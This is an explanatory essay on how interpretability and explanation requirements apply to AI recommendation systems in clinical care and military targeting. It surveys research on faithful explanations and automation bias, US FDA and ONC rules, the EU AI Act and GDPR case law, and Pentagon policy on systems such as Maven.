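# Interpretability as a requirement for AI recommendations in clinical and defence decision support

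## Recommendations, explanations and the people who need them

A decision support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations to help them make a decision. Hospitals use such systems to suggest drugs and tests, and armed forces use them to sort intelligence, compare plans and propose targets. A recommendation is any output that proposes, ranks or scores options for action, and the operator is the clinician or soldier who acts on it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate hand-built decision trees. Machine learning has since shifted much of the work from writing rules to training models on data, and a trained model may contain no rule that anyone wrote or can easily read. Law and policy in both fields still hold a person responsible for the decision and, in differing terms, call for people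 to be able to understand the recommendation.

An intensive-care doctor is treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a screen suggests piperacillin/tazobactam, a broad-spectrum antibiotic combination. Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, put 19 doctors from three German clinical centres in roughly this position. Each doctor reviewed the same five cases after being warned that the pilot model was probably not yet reliable. In one case 14 of 18 doctors accepted the opening suggestion, and in another 16 of 19 rejected it. One doctor thought the drug far-fetched for a patient who had not yet had any antibiotic. Another objected to using such a broad drug when procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, was normal. In one case the procalcitonin field was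 empty, and the doctor had to infer an infection from a low platelet count.

A drug name alone does not settle any of this. Before agreeing, the doctor would want to know whether the model had a procalcitonin value and, if not, what it used instead. The doctor would also want to know whether the model proposes the drug because it suits this patient or because doctors in the training data often prescribed it. One of the 19 remarked that giving this drug for *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood is what happens in practice, but is also the worst thing one can do.

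A targeting officer may be given a list of people ranked by a score. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israel Defense Forces system known publicly mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of those reports, the system combines phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person, and flags the highest scores for possible lethal action. An officer looking at a name near the top needs to know which of these factors put it there. Someone who moves often may be a fighter in hiding or a civilian who has lost their home, and a phone may have passed to a different user. The officer also needs to know what a high rank means, because someone will be ranked first even if nobody on the list is a combatant.

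Both operators also have information that may be missing from the model's inputs, such as an allergy or an observer's report from an hour ago. To combine it with the recommendation, they have to know whether the model has already taken it into account. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes this problem in American courts, where judges use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must factor it in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know it is left out.

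### Opaque models and readable ones

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to understand or kept secret by its owner. Disclosure remedies secrecy but not complexity, because publishing every number inside a large neural network leaves readers understanding it little better than before.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced an output. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles on user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use interpretability, transparency and understandability as synonyms for explainability. The distinction matters because a person can receive a fluent explanation of a model without understanding any better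 how the model works.

One way to get an explanation is to build a readable model, one whose calculation a person can follow. For example, if a score sheet adds points for fever, low blood pressure and age, the clinician can redo the sum and see where a missing value would enter. The other way is to leave the model opaque and apply a second method after it has produced its output. This post-hoc explanation might be a list of influential inputs, a simpler model that imitates the first, or a paragraph of text.

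Rudin objects to post-hoc explanation partly on logical grounds. If the explanatory model matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary, so the two must differ in some cases. If they agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the operator cannot tell whether the current patient is among them.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output (why the model recommended this drug for this patient), while a global explanation covers the whole model (which inputs it relies on across all patients, and where it fails). Neither can replace the other, because an input that hardly matters on average can decide a single case, and local explanations do not show how the model treats a kind of patient it has not been tried on.

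### Who is asking

Disagreement over what counts as a good explanation goes back at least to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which applied hand-written rules in medicine, engineering and geology. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, reports that these programs could print a full trace of their reasoning. Developers found the traces hard to interpret, and end users found them largely unintelligible because the programs did not reason in a way that a human expert would recognise. Developers also wanted explanations to help them test the software, whereas users wanted them to help decide whether to trust it.

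Preece and colleagues distinguished six audiences for explanations. The later *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which works from European law, identifies four: data science teams, human operators, the people a decision affects, and the regulators, judges or auditors who review it. Patients and people near a strike have the most at stake, but they seldom see the recommendation and mostly rely on someone with the power to demand records to pursue their questions. The other three audiences deal with the system directly.

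The operator must decide quickly whether to follow one particular recommendation. *Meaningful XAI* contrasts this person, who must check every output before acting, with the tester and the investigator, who can work more slowly. For clinicians, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* sensibly suggests that an explanation should help distinguish the alternatives, show which evidence supports or weakens each, and make missing information visible. The last of these would have helped the doctors who faced an empty procalcitonin field.

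Developers and testers want to know what the model has learned. They look for patterns over thousands of cases, especially shortcuts, such as predicting illness from which laboratory processed the sample. In practice, they have been the main users of explanation methods. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study, found that engineers and data scientists were the main users even of local explanations, which they used to audit models before release. Few organisations showed these explanations to end users.

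An oversight body is a regulator, inspector, court, investigator or legislature that reviews a system or a decision from outside. To establish what happened and who is accountable, it needs the version of the model that was running at the time, the input data, what appeared on the screen and what the operator did next. It needs the original version because an explanation computed later on an updated model describes a different system.

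One explanation rarely serves all three. If the antibiotic suggestion comes with a bar chart in which low platelets and high lactate have the tallest bars, the doctor can check both values against the patient. A tester learns almost nothing from the chart about how the model handles patients with missing values, and a court cannot learn from it whether the doctor looked at it or whether the hospital knew the model's error rate. Giving everyone the full technical file does not solve the problem because, as Preece and colleagues warn, more detail can overwhelm a user without improving performance. They raise the possibility of a single layered explanation that different readers could read at different levels of detail. This seems reasonable, although any mistake in the underlying account of what the model did would carry through to every layer.

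### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can describe the patient accurately but misstate why the model made its recommendation. Suppose a system recommends a broad-spectrum antibiotic, with the explanation that the patient's high temperature, low blood pressure and raised white-cell count point to a severe bacterial infection. All three readings are correct and the antibiotic is a sound choice, so most clinicians would agree. But the model responded to the code of the admitting ward, because nearly everyone from that ward in the training data received this drug. The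 recommendation stays the same if the three readings are set to normal, but disappears if the ward code is changed. A doctor who accepts the explanation would wrongly believe that the software has assessed how ill the patient is.

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reason for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could imitate its predictions quite well with a rule such as "predicted to be arrested because they are black".

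*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) found the same gap with real clinical data. The study took 307 people with complete records, hid some of their more expensive tests, had a model predict whether mild cognitive impairment would progress to Alzheimer's disease, and then restored the tests to see what changed. The method that divides credit for a prediction among its inputs gave between 12% and 23% of the credit to the hidden tests, depending on how the model filled the gaps. Language models then turned these figures into prose for clinicians. When the wording was left unconstrained, text from the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) mentioned that a test was missing in only 48% of cases. Errors can therefore enter both when the credit is calculated and when the explanation is written.

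Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, such as when a judge mistakes it for the model's real reasoning. Asking readers won't reveal whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Readers can report whether it convinces them, and this affects what they do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study with clinicians, a senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would oblige them to rethink. Another preferred one method because it fitted what they already believed.

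Better decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its reasons. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights never reflect how the system reached its answer. Such highlights may be good enough for an operator deciding whether to follow a recommendation, as long as the pattern holds. They are useless to a tester checking whether the system relies on a shortcut, and an investigator who relied on them would record a false cause.

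They are equally suspicious of readable models, because the claim that a design is interpretable also has to be checked. They doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and their proxies can lead to different verdicts.

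### Trust, reliance and better decisions

Automation bias occurs when operators rely on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, uses the definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

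Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI* (2023) lists the reasons researchers have offered for it: people forgive software's errors less readily, feel they have lost control, or cannot interpret the prediction. Only the last of these would obviously be fixed by explaining the prediction.

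Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on it and insist on distinguishing it from trust. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. Counting how often people agree with the system also reveals little about reliance, because a doctor who had already chosen the recommended drug would have agreed regardless. The informative cases are those where the operator is initially wrong and the system is right, or the reverse. Most of the experiments therefore record a decision both before and after the advice appears.

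Raising trust is a different aim from improving decisions. Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right. An operator who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones follows 70% of each kind. The operator therefore follows 56 right recommendations and overrules 6 wrong ones, making 62 correct decisions. Now suppose an explanation persuades the operator to follow 90% of each kind but does not help with spotting errors. Correct decisions rise to 74, but the operator accepts 18 wrong recommendations instead of 14. If conditions change, say because an enemy alters its habits, and only 40 of the 100 recommendations are right, the same explanation lowers the number of correct decisions from 46 to 42.

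*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that draws on several types of data, found something close to the favourable half of that example. Adding plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave a single overall verdict and by 3.8 points when it broke the verdict down. But the explanations increased agreement with right and wrong advice by about the same amount, so the gain doesn't show that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. An earlier review, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), concluded that explanations often fail to produce appropriate reliance and sometimes make it worse.

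Most of this evidence comes from lay people or crowd workers, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They do not have the knowledge of a doctor or a targeting officer, and they do not have to answer for the result.

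## What health law asks of a clinical recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software meant to help diagnose or treat disease. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, partly because a clinician could check its recommendations. To qualify for the exclusion, a product must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version of 6 January, explains how the agency interprets those criteria. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the statute in other ways, but it is the best indication of which products FDA will not regulate.

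### The four criteria

The first criterion is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. FDA takes "pattern" to mean repeated or sequential measurements, so the software may use a single blood glucose result but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Genetic sequences also count as patterns. Neural networks that read scans, pathology slides or heart tracings therefore remain devices, however good their explanations are.

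Under the second criterion, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as practice guidelines and published studies. FDA takes this to mean information that clinicians might discuss with each other or with the patient, and whose relevance is supported by well-understood and accepted sources. Software may therefore use a radiologist's written report of a scan, even though it is not allowed to analyse the scan itself.

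Under the third criterion, the software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The FDA accepts a ranked or unranked list of options, but not a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, which it regards as directing the clinician's judgement. Software that advises patients or their carers also fails this criterion.

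The fourth criterion concerns explanation. The developer must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient. FDA judges this intent largely from the software's design and labelling. It says that some developers may need usability testing, but a product can meet the criterion without evidence that clinicians follow its good recommendations and overrule its bad ones.

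### What the clinician should be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers provide the following in plain language:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality of data it requires
- the general method behind the recommendations, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning
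- the data behind the model, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients and whether the developer validated the model on separate data
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable
- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

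Most of this can go in the labelling, where it is the same for every patient, but the last item has to come with the output. To avoid overloading the reader, FDA also wants developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available, which is close to the layered explanation that Preece and colleagues proposed.

These items describe the system's evidence and logic. A developer could supply all of them without being able to trace how a neural network's millions of numerical settings turned one patient's record into one recommendation. FDA adds that clinicians will find it helpful to understand how the logic was applied to their patient, but its examples are procedures that someone could write down, such as matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline or comparing them with a reference database.

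### A kidney-disease example and a harder case

The FDA's first worked example is software that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, in which the kidneys can no longer sustain life unaided. The software compares the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details in the patient's record with practice guidelines.

FDA describes the information the clinician receives. The labelling states the intended use, user and patients. The decision is not urgent, and the clinician has the time and training to understand the guidelines. The developer identifies the inputs and sets data-quality requirements so that the software can extract the right items from the record. A plain-language account explains how the developer built and validated the algorithm and names the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them. The output shows how the patient's details match the criteria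 for each treatment option and whether any expected input was missing.

Suppose the software lists a form of dialysis and reports that it could not find one blood result. A kidney specialist can open the guideline, see whether that result matters for this option, and order the test if it does. This works because the software is a readable model. It produces its output by matching the patient to the guideline, so an accurate description of the match is also a faithful explanation. A trained network could produce the same list without using any of the guideline's criteria.

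A later example in the guidance is closer to that situation. A model trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. The decision is not urgent, and the labelling gives the purpose, intended user and patient population. FDA would still treat the software as a device because the developer has not adequately disclosed which information the model takes from the record and the radiologist's report. Clinicians also cannot tell how independent the development and validation data were, how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or understand the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

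That third objection is the closest FDA comes to asking why the model made its recommendation. The guidance does not explain how a developer should identify the key variables or how anyone should check that the list is correct. A developer could compute an attribution, a number for each input saying how much it contributed to the output, and display the largest values. That display might well satisfy FDA even if it attributed part of the output to inputs the model never had, as attributions did in Kamalov's dementia study.

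Software can also fail the criterion when its method is easy to follow. FDA describes a program that ranks depression treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. FDA would regulate it as a device because the developer does not supply the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. A similar program for chemotherapy meets the criterion because it provides both, along with the warnings from the drugs' labels.

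An opaque model can therefore qualify, but only if its developer confines it to records and reports, keeps it away from urgent decisions and, in most cases, has it offer several options. The developer must also disclose the inputs, data and validation results, and tell the clinician which variables mattered for the individual patient and which were missing. Developers of language models may find the data requirement hardest to meet, because few companies publish the full training data of a general-purpose model. The law firm McDermott, in *FDA loosens the reins*, advises these developers to consider whether training data is accessible enough for a clinician to complete an independent review.

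Software that fails the fourth criterion remains a medical device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. In effect, FDA leaves the checking to clinicians if they can review the basis of a recommendation. Otherwise, the agency can examine the product's safety and effectiveness itself. An opaque model with strong trial results can therefore still reach patients through FDA review, even if it offers little explanation for its recommendations.

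### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It also says that urgency worsens automation bias, since people have less opportunity to consider other information. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if a full explanation is readily available.

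A small change in a product's purpose can move it across this line. FDA is willing to leave software unregulated if it predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker, but not if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The agency likewise distinguishes between choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain and choosing one for acute pain after an injury. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, their slides for an FDA briefing in March, Faruq and Deoras (2026) list both urgent versions as failing the fourth criterion and note that FDA no longer considers urgency under the third. The agency has not said how many hours make a decision time-critical, and it treats software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure as time-critical without giving any time limit.

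The cardiovascular score raises a second problem: it gives one specific output, and FDA reads the third criterion as requiring options. Since January 2026 the agency has tolerated a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this policy of enforcement discretion, the product is still legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use, and one that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. FDA gives no general test, so the developer must initially judge whether a second option is clinically appropriate.

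The sepsis system that Düvel and colleagues studied in Germany would probably not benefit if a company sold it in the United States, because antibiotic decisions in sepsis are urgent. The doctors also disagreed about the suggested drug, so it would be hard to argue that only one choice was appropriate.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation. That seems right for the fourth criterion, since FDA has kept the substance of the disclosures and added advice on presenting them.

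### The rule on source attributes, and its removal

Another American rule dealt with the same information through electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for record systems. Certification is formally voluntary, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* points out that health-care providers need certified systems to take part in a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid.

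In January 2024 ONC published a rule, HTI-1, that set new certification requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). Developers of certified systems had to give users "source attributes", facts about where a tool came from and how it was made. They had until the end of that year to comply, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association. The attributes included the developer and funder, the output, intended and out-of-scope uses, descriptions of training and test data, and whether the tool used demographic data or information about social circumstances. Users had to be able to read a plain-language description on the screen, by drilling down or by following a link. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) notes that the duty covered predictive tools supplied as part of the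 certified system. A hospital that bought a model separately might therefore not have received the same information.

Officials compared these attributes to a "model card", a standard summary sheet for an AI model. A model card helps a hospital decide whether to install a tool, and can show a doctor that nobody tested the tool on patients like theirs. But the card is the same for every patient, so it cannot show why the tool recommended a particular drug for one of them.

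In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping the requirement as part of HTI-5, a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives the agency's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and consistency with the White House's deregulatory policy. The first reason has merit, because a disclosure that no doctor opens cannot improve a prescription. But it is a weaker reason to stop collecting the information, which hospital buyers and investigators can use even if the prescribing doctor does not. ONC received more than 6,400 comments, and TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision support criterion unchanged.

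ONC scaled back much of the package, and its final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 certification criteria. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule still ends all the source-attribute requirements and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January. Developers may still owe hospitals information under contracts, and National Law Review advises them to check their obligations under FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law too. The rule leaves FDA's recommendations under the fourth criterion as the main federal statement of what clinicians should be told about software outside device regulation.

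### The European Union's AI Act

In the United States, a product that clinicians can review may avoid device regulation. The EU does not offer this exemption. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, a product that must pass an outside assessment as a medical device must generally meet transparency and oversight duties as well. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product for which EU law already requires such an assessment. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into this group. A separate list, Annex III, also classes specific uses as high-risk in fields such as employment, credit and emergency services.

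Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to make those systems transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups and details of the input and training data. They must also describe, "where applicable", any technical capability to provide information that helps explain the output. A provider could read "where applicable" to mean that it must document an explanation tool if there is one, but need not build one. The general duty to make outputs interpretable counts against this reading, but the article does not specify a method or define how much transparency is enough.

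Article 14, on human oversight, requires a provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article links especially to systems that give recommendations for human decisions. The EU legislature, like FDA, treats over-reliance as a foreseeable result of the software's design, but it does not exclude urgent uses as FDA does. The provider of a sepsis alarm must therefore make it possible for a hurried doctor to interpret the alarm. A separate duty to keep logs covers records of what the system did.

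Article 86 gives a person affected by a deployer's decision the right to ask the deployer for an explanation if the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could probably answer by saying that a triage score was one of three things the nurse considered, without explaining how the model reached the score.

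The Article 86 right to an explanation has limited reach in medicine because it applies only to systems on the Annex III list. That list includes emergency patient triage, decisions about eligibility for public health-care services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not treatment recommendations in general. A patient given an antibiotic on a model's recommendation would normally have no claim under Article 86, even though the software is high-risk as a medical device.

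These protections will also reach hospitals later than the legislature first planned. High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports that an amending law has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 would therefore apply to most clinical software from August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

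### "Meaningful information" about an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already contains a right to explanation: Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She asked the credit-check company how it had assessed her, and the dispute over its answer reached a court in Vienna, which referred questions to the Court of Justice.

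The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, for example, that the applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

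The words "actually applied" bring the judgment closer to requiring faithful explanations than anything in the FDA guidance or the AI Act. A persuasive account of why someone might be a poor credit risk would not be enough if the model had used something else. The suggested remedy can also be tested, since an auditor with access to the model can change the input and see whether the result changes. But it is still only a partial account, because many different changes might reverse the same result, and a company that picks one can leave out the input the person would most want to challenge.

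The Court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This might help patients if a software vendor refused to disclose how its model worked.

Patients will seldom be able to use the judgment directly, however. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor who reviews a recommendation before prescribing has made the decision. But in an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose staff almost always follow the software,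 and the hospital would then want evidence that its doctors sometimes overrule it.

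## What military policy and the law of war ask

The FDA clears some medical software, but no outside agency clears targeting software before commanders use it. In defence, the demand for explanations comes from the armed forces' own policies and, less directly, from the law of war. Both deal mainly with weapons and attacks, so applying them to software that only gives advice takes some interpretation.

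### What the Maven Smart System recommends

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started Maven in 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to GAO, Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, and military commands use the results to locate objects and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

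The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built around such detection models, does more than those models. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as software for intelligence and targeting. It gives commanders a shared picture of the available intelligence, but does not plan missions or keep friendly aircraft out of each other's way. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the department's plans and budget.

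Most of what the public knows about how Maven nominates targets comes from journalists. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that the software put several kinds of data on one screen, including satellite images and location data, and drew yellow boxes around potential targets. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that it had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. Her command had also tested an engine that suggested which weapon to use and in what order to attack, but the engine often did worse than people. She said a person checked the output at every step.

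In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, a Pentagon official still gives that assurance, stating that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This establishes who officially decides, but not how much that person knows about why the software made a recommendation. An officer can check the image when Maven draws a box around a truck, but has no image to check when a system flags a person from phone records, as Lavender reportedly does.

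### The explainability clause in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Hardware and software must also have appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Which technologies and data sources are appropriate depends on the possible consequences of an unintended attack or of outsiders interfering with the system.

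Because the clause says "explainable by" rather than "explainable to", someone relevant, perhaps an engineer, must be able to explain the technology, but the system need not explain anything to the operator. The clause also covers technologies and data sources, whereas FDA's fourth criterion concerns the basis of each recommendation. A contractor could probably comply by employing people who can describe the network, its training images and its test results, even if none of them could work out why it marked a particular truck.

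A separate paragraph of the directive requires the operator's interface to be readily understandable, show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet these requirements without explaining why the truck is on the screen.

The directive also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. One of them, "traceable", requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how the department developed it and how it operates. It mentions auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, which would help an investigator find out which data trained a model and who approved it. But a well-documented model can still be completely opaque, since an investigator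 could know exactly how engineers built a network without knowing what it responded to in a particular image.

### Decision support outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, or autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Headquarters software that sorts intelligence, compares plans or proposes targets does not itself launch weapons, so on a natural reading the explainability clause does not cover it.

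The boundary is less clear when the same kind of software is part of a weapon. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and prioritise potential targets for the operator, and the clause then covers that function. If a separate program performs the function and sends its list to a gun crew, the clause may no longer apply, although the person approving the target needs the same information in both cases.

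Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall under the Pentagon's definitions, and recommends an update to cover them. CSIS would go further and treat the software that directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right, because the choice of target increasingly happens there. But its proposed definition still requires the software to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so Maven would not meet it when its nominations wait for an officer's approval. To bring recommendations under the explainability clause, the Pentagon would also have to extend the semi-autonomous category to separate software, or write a rule for decision support.

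The 2020 principles apply to all the department's AI, including Maven, but their enforcement is weak. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six "Responsible AI" tenets based on the principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointing out that the memo is "not a department instruction". GAO surveyed officials working on 10 AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses that the department reported in February, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, contractors build to the requirements, and adding explanations to a system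 designed without them is expensive.

The office that promotes the tenets is also understaffed. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap.

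### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to attack. It did not announce the change or publish the text, but Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine describes humans initiating actions in current practice, and "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in the future. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

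This would be a large change for an operator. An officer who starts an action can wait for a reason to act, while one who monitors has to find a reason to stop something already under way, usually with less time. The doctrine does warn against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a multi-year process, so this year's politics alone do not explain it.

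Two months later, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's policy, which calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not mention explainability. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

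A system could have all four properties and still be opaque to the person using it. Engineers can steer a neural network by retraining it, and a commander can switch it off after seeing bad results, without either knowing why it nominated a particular building. However, the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to delete the explainability clause. It also orders standard methods for testing and evaluation, and the people drafting those could include tests of explanations.

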